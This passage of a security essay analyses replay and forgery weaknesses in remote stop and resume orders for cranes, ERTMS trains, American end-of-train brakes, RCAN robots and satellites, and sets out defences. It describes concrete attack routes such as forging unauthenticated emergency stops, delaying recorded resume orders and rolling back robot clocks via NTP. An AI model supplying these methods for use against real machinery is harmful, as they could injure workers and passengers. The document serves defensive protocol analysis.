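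ICS-CERT told Telecrane users to put their control systems behind firewalls and keep them off the internet, but neither measure stops someone from replaying a recorded radio signal. The useful part of the official advice is to update the firmware. Andersson and colleagues rate a rolling-code patch as very easy to write but hard to install, because a technician has to climb to the receiver, open its case and connect a programmer. One factory crane they found had received its radio remote in 2012, and nobody had touched it since. The remote and receiver also have to match, because if a technician updates only the receiver, it may reject everything the old remote sends, including the emergency stop.

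For now, they recommend virtual fencing, in which the receiver accepts orders only while the remote is within range of a second link, such as an infrared beam. Only one of about a dozen cranes they examined on site had it. The fence limits replays to times when the real remote is nearby. But a receiver that ignores every order from outside the fence also ignores an emergency stop from an operator who has run clear of a falling load, so the machine should either halt when the operator leaves the fence or accept stops from anywhere.

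### European rules from 2027

The European Union's 2023 Machinery Regulation will be the first major test of whether such remotes can still be sold. According to a 2026 Northern Ireland Assembly document, it applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the old Machinery Directive. Control systems must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" that could lead to a hazardous situation. A machine may start, or restart after any stoppage, only when someone deliberately operates a control, except in automatic modes where starting without this creates no hazard. An emergency stop must stay engaged until someone specifically releases it, and the release may only permit a restart, not cause one.

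A replayed start clearly conflicts with these rules because nobody pressed the start control, though the rules do not mention counters or nonces. It is less clear whether a replay violates the requirement that remote-controlled mobile machinery respond only to signals from "the intended control units", since the recording is a copy of a signal from such a unit. Repeatedly replaying a stop may not violate the rules at all if a halted machine endangers nobody. The regulation also requires mobile machines to halt automatically when no validation signal arrives within a set time, so a maker cannot counter jamming by letting the machine keep running without that signal.

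More detail may come from CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft standard on protecting machines against corruption of their signals, software and data. It covers interfaces to remote devices and has a clause on cryptography. Under the draft, vulnerabilities are assessed only by their effect on functional safety, so a needless halt again gets little weight. CENELEC's members had until 27 February 2026 to comment, and the CENELEC catalogue lists the standard as unpublished.

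CEMA's *Joint industry Position on cybersecurity provisions in the Machinery Regulation* (2026), which several other trade associations signed, asked the European Commission to give manufacturers more time by delaying the cybersecurity requirements until 11 December 2027. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, takes full effect on that date. It requires makers to fix vulnerabilities during a support period, normally at least five years. This would help with cases like Autec's and Elca's, although a crane remote can easily stay in service longer than that. The CENELEC draft does not apply to machinery installed before its publication, so the factory crane with the 2012 remote would keep accepting recorded signals until its owner replaced the remote.

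## Train emergency stops: orders accepted without authentication

The crane remotes did not check whether any order was fresh. Europe's train control system carefully checks the freshness of orders that let a train move, but its designers exempted emergency stops from both this check and authentication.

The European Rail Traffic Management System (ERTMS) is a standard meant to replace the many national signalling systems. On lines with its Level 2 equipment, drivers do not need signals beside the track. Instead, a control centre called a Radio Block Centre, which typically covers about 70 kilometres, sends each train a movement authority over GSM-R, a railway version of the GSM mobile phone network. The movement authority sets how far and how fast the train may go, and an on-board computer brakes the train if the driver exceeds either limit. It works like a resume order that expires after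 a set distance instead of a set time.

### One challenge per connection

These orders are sent using a protocol called EuroRadio, which de Ruiter, Thomas and Chothia describe in *A Formal Security Analysis of ERTMS Train to Trackside Protocols* (2016). The train and the control centre share a long-term secret key. When a train connects, it sends a random 64-bit number, and the control centre replies with a random number of its own. Each side computes a session key from the two numbers and the shared key, then sends a MAC made with the session key to prove that it has it. From then on, every normal message carries a MAC made with the session key rather than the long-term key.

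This is the nonce check from the first section, done once per connection instead of once per order. A movement authority recorded yesterday carries a MAC made with yesterday's key, so the train rejects it today. The scheme also copes with restarts, because a train that has lost its memory has to connect again and gets a new key, under which no old order is valid. The protocol's specification, *EuroRadio FIS* (2023) by the signalling companies' group UNISIG, allows 40 seconds for the exchange, so an attacker cannot hold back a reply for long.

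Within a connection, a 32-bit timestamp in each message prevents replay. The receiver discards any message whose timestamp is not greater than the last one. Only the order of the values matters, so the timestamp works as an increasing counter that can skip numbers. If it advanced a hundred times a second, it would take 497 days to run out, far longer than any train stays connected.

The control centre keeps a separate clock for each train and sets it from the train's first message. Neither side therefore needs to know the real time, and a train whose clock is an hour wrong still accepts genuine orders. If the train's clock jumped back mid-journey, the control centre would discard the train's reports, but the train would keep accepting orders because it compares each one only with the previous order.

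The equipment needs the actual time only when a train connects. Under version 3.2.0 of UNISIG's *EuroRadio FIS*, an older edition, it checks the validity period of the long-term keys against universal time before connecting. A key that expires during a journey does not end the connection, so a faulty clock can prevent a new connection but cannot end an existing one.

This counter, like any other, does not stop an attacker who delays a message and also holds back every later one. The train could measure the delay, since both clocks follow its own, but the counter rule alone does not include that check.

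### Emergency stops skip the check

EuroRadio has a second, higher priority for urgent messages, which carry no MAC. In version 3.2.0 of the specification, UNISIG writes that the protocol transmits them "unreliably and non-safely". According to *An Attack Against Message Authentication in the ERTMS Train to Trackside Communication* (Chothia, Ordean and colleagues, 2017), only unconditional and conditional emergency stops may use this priority. An unconditional stop applies at once. A conditional stop names a stopping point and has no effect if the train has already passed it.

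A train accepts an unauthenticated emergency stop only after it has set up an authenticated connection. An attacker cannot open a connection without the shared key, so they have to insert the stop into a genuine one. The train must acknowledge every emergency stop, and the control centre can revoke it. The acknowledgement and the revocation are normal messages and must pass the full check.

The designers thus applied the argument for unequal checks, but they went further than it requires, since they could have kept the MAC and relaxed only the freshness check. Without a MAC, an attacker doesn't need a recording, because anyone who knows the message format can write a new stop. A timestamp doesn't help either, since the attacker can choose its value. The train must not store that timestamp, because a forged stop with the highest possible value would then make the train discard every later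 message, including the order that revokes the stop.

Exempting emergency stops from authentication also saves very little. The MAC adds only eight bytes, and de Ruiter and colleagues point out that a receiver can process an urgent message first and still check its MAC. A corrupted key could make a train refuse a genuine stop, and they suggest falling back on voice radio in that case. This could happen only mid-journey, because a train accepts a high-priority stop only on a connection that began with working keys. The 2023 specification lists the loss of a session key as an error, after which the train can open a new connection.

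### What the formal analysis found

De Ruiter and colleagues tested the protocol with ProVerif, a program that checks security protocols automatically. The user writes a model of the protocol, and ProVerif tries to prove that the protocol has a given property against an attacker who can read, block, alter and insert any message but cannot break the cryptography. The model places no limit on the number of trains and control centres. If ProVerif finds no attack, none is possible in the model, but it sometimes reports attacks that would not work.

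The model covers the connection set-up, followed by three messages from a train to a control centre. To test for replay, the researchers marked each sending and each receipt of a message with an event, then used ProVerif to check that every receipt matches a separate sending. If an attacker could deliver one message twice, two receipts would match the same sending and the proof would fail. The test for forged messages only requires that the train sent the message at some point. The test for deletion requires that the second message to arrive is the second one the train sent. The researchers then repeated the tests on a model of the emergency stops, without MACs or timestamp checks.

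| Property | Normal messages | Emergency stops |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker cannot learn the keys | Holds | Holds |
| Train and control centre agree on a session key | Holds | Holds |
| The attacker cannot insert a message | Holds | Fails |
| The attacker cannot replay a message | Holds | Fails |
| The attacker cannot change the order of messages | Holds | Fails |
| The receiver notices a missing message | Fails | Fails |

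The last row describes a weakness of the timestamp. Suppose a train has accepted a message stamped 1,000. The control centre sends a shorter movement authority stamped 1,050, and an attacker blocks it. The train then accepts the next message, stamped 1,100, because 1,100 is higher than 1,000, and it cannot detect that a message is missing. If the control centre numbered its messages consecutively, the train could detect the gap. De Ruiter and colleagues recommend such a counter, which would require changing the message format and writing rules for how a train should respond to a gap.

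A blocked emergency stop is the worst case, because the train may run on into danger. The control centre can notice that no acknowledgement arrives, but a voice call may be its only other way to reach the train. When a train obeys a forged stop, the control centre should receive an acknowledgement of an order it never sent, which would quickly reveal the attack as long as the train is within radio coverage.

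The analysis also found that an attacker could redirect a connecting train to the wrong control centre, because the specification did not require the train to compare the identity it receives with the one it expects. Restarts make this more likely, since a train that has lost its memory may not know which identity to expect. A redirected train would receive genuine, fresh orders, but from the controller of a different stretch of track. De Ruiter and colleagues recommend that the train check the identity whenever it knows which one to expect, and abort the connection if the two don't match.

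The model contains only three messages, all from train to control centre, whereas an emergency stop travels the other way. The check is much the same in both directions, so the results probably carry over. The model also represents the sequence of messages but not the time between them, so it could not have shown that a delayed movement authority still works.

De Ruiter and colleagues rate the problems as moderately critical and see no need to fix them immediately. A forged stop does not directly make trains collide, and inserting data into a GSM-R connection may be difficult, although they say this needs more study. Even with a MAC on every message, an attacker could disrupt traffic by jamming the radio. The standard already includes a timeout as a partial remedy for blocked messages. They still recommend adding a MAC to emergency stops.

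The remark about GSM-R is now less convincing than the rest. A year later Chothia and colleagues, a group that included all three people who wrote the 2016 paper, wrote that an attacker can easily get around GSM-R's security. GSM-R has the same known weaknesses as ordinary GSM, and a train never checks that the base station it connects to is genuine.

### Halting trains at will

*How secure is ERTMS?* (2012), an earlier audit of the ERTMS specifications, treats needless stops as a more serious problem. Bloomfield, Bloomfield and colleagues carried it out for the British government and rail industry. They describe the general philosophy of ERTMS as "if in doubt, stop the train". This makes it hard to cause an accident, but it lets an attacker halt a train at a time and place of their choosing, for example in a tunnel.

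Their list of outcomes to avoid includes an emergency stop that leads passengers to panic and climb out onto the track, where they could die. A needless halt can therefore endanger passengers as well as delay them, and the comparison with jamming leaves out that danger. They devised seven attack scenarios and judged that all seven could disrupt service and four could kill people. They withheld the details, so it is unclear whether any of them relies on a forged emergency stop.

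A forged stop can also do more damage than a short burst of jamming, because somebody has to revoke the stop afterwards. If the train has halted outside radio coverage, the revocation cannot reach it, and the driver has to follow special procedures. An attacker could also send another stop after each revocation, as with the cranes.

The audit, however, gives some support to the view that the missing MAC is not urgent. Bloomfield and colleagues found that most attacks would need physical access to the line and have only local effects. Disrupting a wide area would require compromising the GSM-R network itself. An attacker at the trackside also has other ways to halt a train. Trains find their position from balises, transponders fixed between the rails, and a train halts if a balise it was told to expect is missing. Balises do not authenticate their messages either. Bloomfield and colleagues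 also note that in an emergency a timely response may matter more than a secure one. This is the best argument for the exception, though it is weaker if a MAC adds almost no delay.

In *The risk assessment of ERTMS-based railway systems from a cyber security perspective*, Bloomfield, Bendele and colleagues (2016) separated attacks that cause unsafe movement from attacks that prevent safe movement. They estimated that unsafe movement could kill 100 people or more in the worst case. If an accident was traced to a flaw shared by many systems, they expected that disruption could be nationwide and last several weeks, because operators would have to check every similar device. A wrongly accepted movement authority can therefore cause both deaths and prolonged disruption.

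In 2023 someone disrupted 20 trains in Poland by broadcasting stop commands on an unencrypted radio channel, according to SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. The attack required only an unauthenticated stop order and did not involve EuroRadio.

### When the radio goes silent

ERTMS has a dead-man's switch. Each country sets how long a train may go without receiving a safe message, and what the train does when that time runs out. It can apply the normal brakes, make an emergency stop or do nothing. According to de Ruiter and colleagues, the default is to do nothing, with no time limit.

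With the default settings, an attacker who jams the radio can suppress a genuine emergency stop without causing the train to halt. The train continues to the end of its last movement authority, where the on-board computer stops it. This limits the danger, but an emergency stop usually concerns a problem within the stretch that the train already has permission to use. An attacker can therefore both forge and suppress emergency stops on a railway that keeps the default, and suppressing them is more dangerous.

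A time limit would make a jammed train halt, but it would also cause needless halts whenever the radio fails by itself. De Ruiter and colleagues note that trains pass through places without coverage. The standard lets the trackside tell a train about these gaps in advance, so they do not think the gaps should prevent railways from setting a limit. An attacker should not be able to keep the train running by forging messages, as researchers did with the heartbeats of one crane remote, because the limit depends on safe messages, which need a valid MAC.

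### The 2023 specification and the move to TLS

The current edition of the EuroRadio safety layer, from 2023, no longer has the exception. It has no high-priority service and no message type for it, and every data message carries a MAC. UNISIG's *EuroRadio FIS* (2023), a companion document on the radio connection, records the removal of high-priority data from a diagram in its change log. An emergency stop sent through the new safety layer must therefore go as normal data and pass the same check as a movement authority. Trains and control centres built to the older edition keep the exception until they are upgraded.

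The only message that still has no MAC is the disconnect message, which either side can send to end a connection. UNISIG reasons that this affects only availability, and that an attacker could cut the underlying radio connection anyway. A forged disconnect is weaker than a forged stop, because the train can reconnect and, under the default settings, does not brake. But in a country that has set a time limit, an attacker who keeps disconnecting a train can eventually halt it.

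The next change is to run EuroRadio's safety layer on top of TLS. UNISIG's *ERTMS End-to-End Security* (2023) describes how the train and the control centre identify themselves with digital certificates, while the safety layer above keeps its own MAC. Because the two layers are separate, railways can update the security without having the safety functions approved again. In its *Threat and Risk Analysis* (2023), the ERTMS Users Group, which represents railway operators, expects security to depend on TLS and its certificates under future rules. The centre that distributes today's shared keys will keep operating but will no longer serve as a security measure.

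TLS would only partly close the remaining gaps. It protects everything inside the connection, including the disconnect message. It also numbers its records consecutively, so an attacker cannot remove one message and let the next through, which fixes the undetected deletion found with ProVerif. An attacker can still block everything from some point on, and then only the time limit helps. TLS does not limit how late a message may arrive, as Stoll and colleagues found with the German power limits, so a railway still needs to check the age of a movement authority.

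A second reason for the change is a weakness that Chothia and colleagues found in EuroRadio's MAC, which relies mostly on the old DES cipher. If two messages under one key happen to have the same MAC, an attacker who sees this can recover part of the key and forge a movement authority, which is far worse than a forged stop. The chance of a match reaches 1% only after about 540 million messages. An attacker who monitored every control centre in a country the size of the United Kingdom would need 45 days for a 1% chance of taking control of a train. The 2023 edition still uses this MAC, so it would depend on TLS for protection against the attack.

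Certificates are valid only between two dates, so a train with a badly wrong clock could reject a genuine control centre and fail to connect. UNISIG's design therefore includes a time service that gives trains and trackside equipment the same universal time.

The TLS layer will take a long time to arrive, mostly with GSM-R's successor, the Future Railway Mobile Communication System, because it applies only to packet-switched links and excludes train control over GPRS, the packet service of GSM-R. The *Secure Communication Specification* (2026) from Europe's Rail, the European Union's rail research programme, has a chapter on the layer. The specification first appeared in February 2025 and was corrected in March 2026. The programme's *Migration Guideline* (2026) refers railways to UNISIG's document for the layer itself.

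### The American brake radio

On American freight trains, a device on the last car reports by radio to a device in the locomotive and can apply the rear brakes on command. Their messages carry a BCH checksum, which reveals transmission errors. Computing the checksum requires no key, so anyone can produce one for a message of their own. The receiver can check that a message arrived intact, but not who sent it or when.

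CISA's advisory *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (10 July 2025) lists the flaw as CVE-2025-1727 and rates its severity 8.1 out of 10, or 7.2 on a newer scale. CISA warns that an attacker could stop a train suddenly or "induce brake failure", but doesn't explain how brake failure would happen, beyond the possibility of overwhelming the brakes. If an attacker could cause brake failure, obeying a stop order is not always the safe choice, and the argument for obeying doubtful ones is weaker.

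According to SecurityWeek, the security researcher Neil Smith found the flaw in 2012 and worked with ICS-CERT for several years to get it fixed. The Association of American Railroads, which maintains the protocol, wanted proof from real trains instead of a laboratory, which Smith considered difficult because of what might happen. In 2016 the Boston Review published an article based on Smith's findings, and the association disputed it. Eric Reuter found the flaw independently and presented it at the DEF CON security conference in 2018. Smith reported it again in 2024, which led to the advisory. He also learned that someone had reported it to the association as early as 2005.

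CISA has revised the advisory three times. In August 2025 it removed Hitachi from the list of affected vendors. In September it added DPS Electronics and then a longer list of devices from Wabtec, Siemens and DPS. The last revision, on 18 September, still reports no known attacks.

Sources disagree about how easy an attack would be. Smith said publicly that a cheap transmitter could control a train's brakes from a very long distance, and that an attacker could shut down the national railway system. CISA's acting cybersecurity chief, Chris Butera, replied that an attacker needs physical access to the rail lines, specialised equipment and deep knowledge of the protocol, which makes widespread attacks unlikely. The knowledge is less of an obstacle than he suggests, because Reuter published technical details in 2018 and CISA rates the attack complexity as low in its own advisory. The limited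 range is a better reason to think widespread attacks unlikely. Siemens confirms that an attacker must be within radio range of the device, so halting trains across the country would take many transmitters.

The association announced in May 2025 that it would replace the protocol with a newer radio standard, IEEE 802.16t, starting in 2026, according to CyberInsider's *CISA Warns of 12-Year-Old Flaw That Could Halt Trains Across the US*. In SC Media's *CISA US train braking system flaw threatens derailment*, Smith does not expect the new systems to be ready before 2027. About 25,000 devices in locomotives and 45,000 at the ends of trains need upgrading. Smith estimates this will take five to seven years and cost $7 billion to $10 billion. That is $100,000 to $143,000 per device, so the estimate either includes much more than the devices or is too high.

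Until then, most of CISA's specific advice concerns firewalls, private networks and keeping equipment off the internet, which helps little here, as with the crane remotes.

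## A robot control protocol: ten seconds to accept a stop

RCAN (Robot Communication and Autonomy Network), an open specification for sending commands to robots, requires checks on stop orders, whereas European train designers let emergency stops skip every check. RCAN also requires the robot to receive a stop order within ten seconds by its own clock.

Craig Merry, a software engineer and robotics hobbyist according to the Robot Registry Foundation's *About the Foundation*, wrote the specification after building a robot around a Raspberry Pi, a cheap small computer, and finding no independent body to register it with. The foundation is also his, and it was still looking for co-founders. The specification went from version 1.0 in February 2026 to 3.2 in April, and according to RCAN's *The open protocol for AI-accountable robotics* (2026), anyone may implement it for free.

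There is little evidence that anyone uses RCAN outside Merry's own projects. The notes for version 3.1 justify an incompatible change to one section on the grounds that it has "zero production consumers", and a case study by OpenCastor (2026), Merry's robot software, describes a low-cost arm that a person controls from a computer terminal. RCAN's *SIL / PLe Safety Integrity Declarations* warns that following the specification does not make a robot safety-rated. But few makers publish their acceptance rules, and RCAN's include numbers that anyone can check.

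### The rules of version 1.5

Every message carries a random identifier and the time of sending, and stop and resume orders share one message type, as RCAN's *Message Type Reference* sets out. The freshness rules arrived with version 1.5 in March 2026. Under RCAN's *Replay Attack Prevention*, a robot accepts a message stamped s, arriving when its own clock reads r, if

r − s ≤ W, and the identifier is not in its store.

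The acceptance window W is 30 seconds by default, and the owner can set it anywhere from 5 to 300. For safety messages it is never more than 10 seconds. The store holds the identifiers from the last window, up to 10,000 of them by default. Clocks may be off by 5 seconds in either direction. Stops and resumes then get different treatment:

- A robot obeys an emergency stop up to 10 seconds old even if it has seen the identifier before, and logs the duplicate.
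- It refuses an older emergency stop, to prevent "confusion from severely delayed network delivery".
- It obeys a resume only if the order is fresh and the identifier is new.

Duplicate stops are normal because honest senders retry. Under RCAN's *Quality of Service*, the robot halts as soon as a stop arrives, then has half a second to acknowledge it. A sender that receives no acknowledgment retries up to three times, adding delays of 100, 200 and then 400 milliseconds to the half-second wait. If it waits the full time before each retry, the last copy leaves about 2.2 seconds after the first.

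The same page has a different rule for a repeated stop, which the robot acknowledges again without doing anything else. The two rules give different results only if someone has resumed the robot in between, in which case a replayed stop would halt it again under the first rule but not under the second. The second rule is better because the robot has a record of already using the order. But the first does little harm as long as the clocks agree, since a recording stops working after ten seconds, whereas the crane receivers would have accepted one for years.

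Retries can also mislead an operator about a resume. Suppose the robot accepts a resume and starts moving, but its acknowledgement gets lost. The sender repeats the order, and the robot may refuse it because the identifier is already in its store. If the operator's screen shows only "refused", the operator may think the robot is still halted. RCAN's example refusal includes the detail that the message "was already processed", and the screen needs to show that detail.

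Cutting the window for accepting an order from 30 seconds to 10 makes false acceptance rarer but false rejection more common, which suits a resume but not a stop. The robot would reject a new, correctly signed stop that arrives 11 seconds after it was sent, even though somebody almost certainly pressed the button and the robot is still running. It would be better to reject a stop only if the robot has already accepted a newer resume. If the same operator sent both orders, this comparison does not depend on the robot's clock. If different operators sent them, it depends on how well their clocks agree, and in a close case the robot should halt.

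### What the current version keeps

According to RCAN's index, the current specification is version 3.2.2, and section 8, which used to contain the replay rules, is now about configuration files. RCAN's *Message Format* page, marked as version 2.1, still has two replay rules. A robot must refuse an identifier that repeats within a session, and it should check that the timestamp is within 30 seconds of its own clock in either direction. The page has neither the ten-second limit nor the exemption for duplicate stops.

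A robot built to this text alone can obey a 20-second-old stop, which is an improvement, but it can also obey a 20-second-old resume. That gives an attacker three times as long to delay a resume while somebody walks up to the machine. The time check is also now only a recommendation, and a robot without it would accept a delayed resume of any age until something else, such as the sender's login, expires.

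Some robots may still follow the older rules. RCAN's *SDK Compatibility Matrix* (2026) lists version 1.5 as maintained, although the project's home page marks it as archived. Version 3.7.0 of RCAN's Python toolkit still lists the old replay and clock sections as covered, and its example uses a 30-second window. Two robots could therefore both follow RCAN and react differently to the same late stop.

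### Subtracting the clock error

Let D be the time a message spends on the network and L the robot clock's lead over the sender's clock. The message then looks D + L seconds old on arrival, and a version 1.5 robot refuses a stop when

D + L > 10.

If the 5-second tolerance limits the difference between the two clocks, L is at most 5 seconds and at least 5 seconds remain for the network. But RCAN's *Safety Conformance* describes it as a limit on how far a robot's clock may drift after synchronising with network time, which reads more like a limit on its distance from true time. In that case the robot's clock can be 5 seconds fast and the sender's 5 seconds slow, so L is 10 seconds and no time remains for the network. The robot would refuse every stop from that sender, however quickly it arrived.

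Other details can use up the margin too. The clock requirement covers robots but not the phone or laptop that sends the stop, whose clock may be further off. The robot uses the smaller of the general window and the stop window, so an owner who shortens the general window to 5 seconds also shortens the one for stops. A 5-second lead is then enough to block every stop. A retry that keeps its original timestamp has already used up to 2.2 seconds of the window.

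None of this matters while time synchronisation works. The sample status reports in the specification show errors of about 10 milliseconds, which leaves almost all of the ten seconds. But when a robot loses contact with its time server, its clock drifts. A clock whose quartz crystal is off by 60 parts per million, the worst case for the car keys, gains or loses 5 seconds in about 23 hours.

If the robot's clock is slow, L is negative and orders last longer than intended:

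| Robot's clock compared with the sender's | Version 1.5: when a stop or resume passes the time check | Current text: when it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds ahead | Never | First 20 seconds |
| 5 seconds ahead | First 5 seconds | First 25 seconds |
| Equal | First 10 seconds | First 30 seconds |
| 5 seconds behind | First 15 seconds | First 35 seconds |
| 10 seconds behind | First 20 seconds | First 40 seconds |
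| 1 hour behind | First hour and 10 seconds | Only from 59.5 to 60.5 minutes after sending |

Each entry is both how long a genuine order has to arrive and how long an attacker can use a recording, so changing W can't improve one without worsening the other. The last row shows the worst case for the current rule. A robot whose clock is an hour slow refuses a stop the operator has just sent, because it seems to come from the future, and accepts a resume recorded an hour ago.

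Pressing the button again does not help, since each new stop carries the same error. RCAN's *Safety Invariants* requires a robot to halt when its connection fails, but that rule does not apply here because the connection is working and the robot is rejecting the stops it receives. That leaves the robot's own sensors and, if it has one, a physical stop button.

Version 1.5 has a rule for a robot that detects that its clock is unreliable. Such a robot takes commands only from its owner's devices on the same network, and it accepts an emergency stop whatever the state of its clock. The sensible reading would be that it also skips the age check, since otherwise this rule conflicts with refusing stale stops. But the rule doesn't cover clock errors that the robot fails to detect. A robot that has synchronised to a wrong time still reports itself as synchronised, and its status never shows a fault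 in the sender's clock.

Each message also carries a token, a signed record of who the sender is and what they may do. RCAN's *Authentication* requires the robot to check when the token was issued and when it expires. In the document's example, these times are one day apart. A robot whose clock jumps forward by a day would treat such a token as expired and reject the stop, whatever the stop's timestamp.

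### Orders stamped in the future

The formula in version 1.5 rejects only messages that are too old. A message stamped an hour in the future has an age of minus one hour, which is less than ten seconds, so it passes.

*A Security Risk of Depending on Synchronized Clocks* (Li Gong, 1992) describes an attack on messages from a sender whose clock is fast. The attacker suppresses a message and replays it once the receiver's clock has caught up with the timestamp. Correcting the sender's clock in the meantime does not prevent the attack, because the attacker still has the signed message with the wrong time.

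Suppose an operator's tablet runs an hour fast. At 14:00 the operator sends a resume, which the tablet stamps 15:00, and an attacker blocks it and keeps a copy. The operator corrects the clock and sends another resume, which works. At 14:40 a technician halts the robot and reaches inside. The attacker can now deliver the first resume, since its identifier is new to the robot and its timestamp passes the formula. A version 1.5 robot will accept it until 15:00:10.

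The two-sided check in the current text would refuse that resume until 14:59:30 and then accept it for a minute. That is much better, though the technician may still be there. Either of two measures eliminates the remaining risk: the owner can replace the signing key whenever a sender's clock turns out to have been fast, or the robot can require each resume to identify the stop it answers, as in the lock example of the first section. Blockchain contracts can avoid wall clocks by counting expiry in blocks.

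For a stop, the limit on future timestamps does more harm than good, as the last row of the table shows. Without the limit, a stop from a fast clock can cause needless halts. Because version 1.5 acts on duplicates, an attacker with a stop stamped an hour ahead could also halt the robot after every restart for an hour. Refusing identifiers already used would prevent these repeated halts, provided the robot stores the identifiers for long enough.

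RCAN doesn't specify whether an identifier ages from its arrival or from its timestamp, so it's unclear how long a robot should store one. If it ages from arrival, a robot with default settings discards it after 30 seconds, while a resume order whose sender's clock was L' seconds ahead stays fresh for 10 + L' seconds. If L' is above 20, the robot could accept the same resume twice. INK's *Replay Protection*, part of a protocol for messages between software agents, avoids this problem. Agents refuse messages more than 5 minutes old or more than 30 seconds ahead, so a message can pass for at most five and a half minutes. They store identifiers for ten minutes.

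### What Kerberos learned about clocks

Kerberos, a login system that MIT developed in the 1980s and that Windows networks still use, makes this kind of check. A client proves its identity with an encrypted timestamp, and the server typically accepts one that differs from its own clock by up to five minutes. That is thirty times RCAN's limit for a stop, although a refusal in Kerberos usually does nothing worse than prevent somebody from logging in.

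Even a five-minute allowance for clock differences caused trouble in Kerberos. *Kerberos With Clocks Adrift* (Davis, Geer and Ts'o, 1996) describes technical and political problems, as well as difficulty with portable computers that are often offline. It proposes a remedy that doesn't require correct clocks. The client learns the difference between its clock and the server's when it logs in, and corrects its later timestamps by that amount.

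The Kerberos standard, *RFC 4120* (Neuman, Yu and colleagues, 2005), supports something similar, because a server that rejects a request for clock skew includes its own time in the error message. An RCAN sender could do the same with little change. The robot's refusal of a stale stop carries a timestamp, so the sender's software could read the robot's time from it, sign a new stop with a corrected time and send it within a second. An attacker who forged the refusal could trick the software into signing a stop with a future timestamp, which risks a needless halt. The software should not correct a resume this way, for the reason Gong gave.

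*RFC 4120* also requires a server that has lost its list of recent requests to reject all requests until the acceptance window has passed (see the first section). RCAN has no such rule. A robot could apply the rule to resumes and ordinary commands while still obeying stops.

### Attacks on network time

Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The client notes when its question leaves (t1) and when the answer returns (t4), and the server adds when the question arrived (t2) and when the answer left (t3). The client then estimates its error as

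((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2.

An ordinary Network Time Protocol exchange is not authenticated, so an attacker between client and server can forge the reply. *Attacking the Network Time Protocol* (Malhotra, Cohen and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker elsewhere on the internet could also make a computer all but stop updating its clock, by forging the message an overloaded server uses to tell clients to send requests less often. The paper also identified restarts as a weakness, because many clients then accept a time correction of any size.

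An RCAN robot is most vulnerable to replay when it restarts. Small computers often have no battery-backed clock, and RCAN recommends that they fetch the time when they boot. An attacker who answers with yesterday's time makes orders recorded yesterday appear fresh. The robot's store of identifiers is likely to be empty after the restart, and a one-day token from yesterday may not have expired. A recorded resume order then passes every check, and the robot reports its clock as synchronised.

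The main defence is Network Time Security, a 2020 extension that authenticates the server's answers. RCAN allows it but also allows plain NTP, and it recommends a public pool of time servers that clients normally query without authentication. A robot that accepts remote resume orders has good reason to require Network Time Security. It can also save the time to disk at regular intervals and refuse to start its clock from an earlier time, as some Linux time services do. This prevents an attacker from setting the clock back further than the last saved time.

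An attacker can still delay authenticated messages. The formula assumes that the question and the answer take equally long, so delaying one of them by x seconds shifts the clock by x/2. In *RFC 8915* (2020), the standard for Network Time Security, Franke, Sibold and colleagues say that cryptography cannot fix this but that the error has a limit. A client that ignores servers with a round trip of more than one second, the usual setting, can be wrong by at most half a second. If the robot and the sender are each half a second off in opposite directions, L is 1 and a stop still has 9 seconds to arrive. A ten-second limit is therefore workable with Network Time Security but risky with plain NTP.

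### Checking for replay before the signature

A robot running RCAN version 1.5 checks a message's timestamp and identifier before verifying its signature. According to RCAN, verification takes enough computation that an attacker could otherwise keep the robot busy by flooding it with old messages.

The replay check spares the robot from verifying signatures only on exact copies. An attacker who puts a new identifier and the current time on each message gets past the check, and the robot still has to verify the signature. Verification is also not much work, since a Raspberry Pi can verify thousands of Ed25519 signatures, the kind version 1.5 uses, every second.

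If the robot stores an order's identifier before checking the signature, an eavesdropper can block a genuine order by sending a forged message with the same identifier and an invalid signature. If the forgery arrives first, the robot stores the identifier, discards the forgery, and then refuses the genuine order as a replay. The identifiers are random, so the attacker cannot prepare forgeries in advance and has to get one to the robot before the genuine order arrives. Radio noise makes this easier, because if it destroys the first copy of the order at the robot but not at the attacker, the forgery only has to arrive before the retry. The robot then replies to the retry that it has already processed the order, and under RCAN's rules the sender must not try again.

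Whether real robots are vulnerable depends on their code, but the tools make the mistake easy. In the Python toolkit's example, one function both checks and records an identifier. A developer who calls it where the specification places the replay check will record identifiers from unauthenticated messages.

An attacker can also fill the store with forgeries. With 10,000 places and a 30-second window, 334 messages a second are enough. RCAN doesn't specify what a robot does when the store is full. If the robot drops the oldest identifiers early, a recorded command can work again. An attacker who sends 2,000 forgeries a second could then replay a resume command after five seconds, while it is still fresh. If the robot refuses new messages, genuine commands fail.

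The robot can fix this without extra computation by looking up the identifier first, then verifying the signature, and storing the identifier only if the signature is valid. It still rejects copies without verifying their signatures, and it never stores identifiers from forged orders. DTLS, the protocol for small devices mentioned in the first section, works this way. Its receiver moves the acceptance window forward only after a message passes the authentication check.

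Under version 1.5, the exemption for duplicates protects an emergency stop from this kind of blocking, because the robot obeys a fresh stop even when the identifier is already in its store. Resumes and ordinary commands have no such protection. Blocking a resume only leaves the robot idle until the operator issues a new one, but blocking a command to back away from somebody could lead to injury. The current text has no exemption, so the same mistake in the code could block a stop. It puts the token check first, but this doesn't stop an attacker who can read the traffic and copy the token from the genuine message into the forged one, because only the signature ties the identifier to the sender.

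An emergency stop for a whole group of robots may also fall outside the exemption. RCAN sends it as a fleet command, which is a different message type from the safety messages that have the ten-second window and the exemption for stops. A robot that decides by message type would accept the order for up to 30 seconds and refuse it if its identifier was already in the store. The order has to reach up to 100 robots within half a second on a local network. A sender that cannot do this must send each robot its own emergency stop, which does have the exemption.

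## Satellites: command counters that must survive a restart

If every remote safeguard on a satellite fails, nobody can walk up to it as they could to a crane or a robot. Every satellite must still obey one stop order, a command from the ground to end its radio transmissions immediately. No. 22.1 of ITU's *Space services*, the article on satellites in the international Radio Regulations, requires satellites to carry devices that carry out this order, to end interference with other users. The International Amateur Radio Union (IARU, 2019) advises that the cut-off should work independently of all other systems on board.

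Not every satellite has had a device for stopping its transmissions on command. ITU's *Cessation of emissions* (2003), a circular reminding operators of the rule, warned that some designs might not include the device. The American rule, *Cessation of emissions* in the Code of Federal Regulations, also accepts a timer or a limited battery life. A timer stops transmissions unless it is extended, so no stop order has to arrive, but any command that extends it works like a resume order and needs the strict freshness check.

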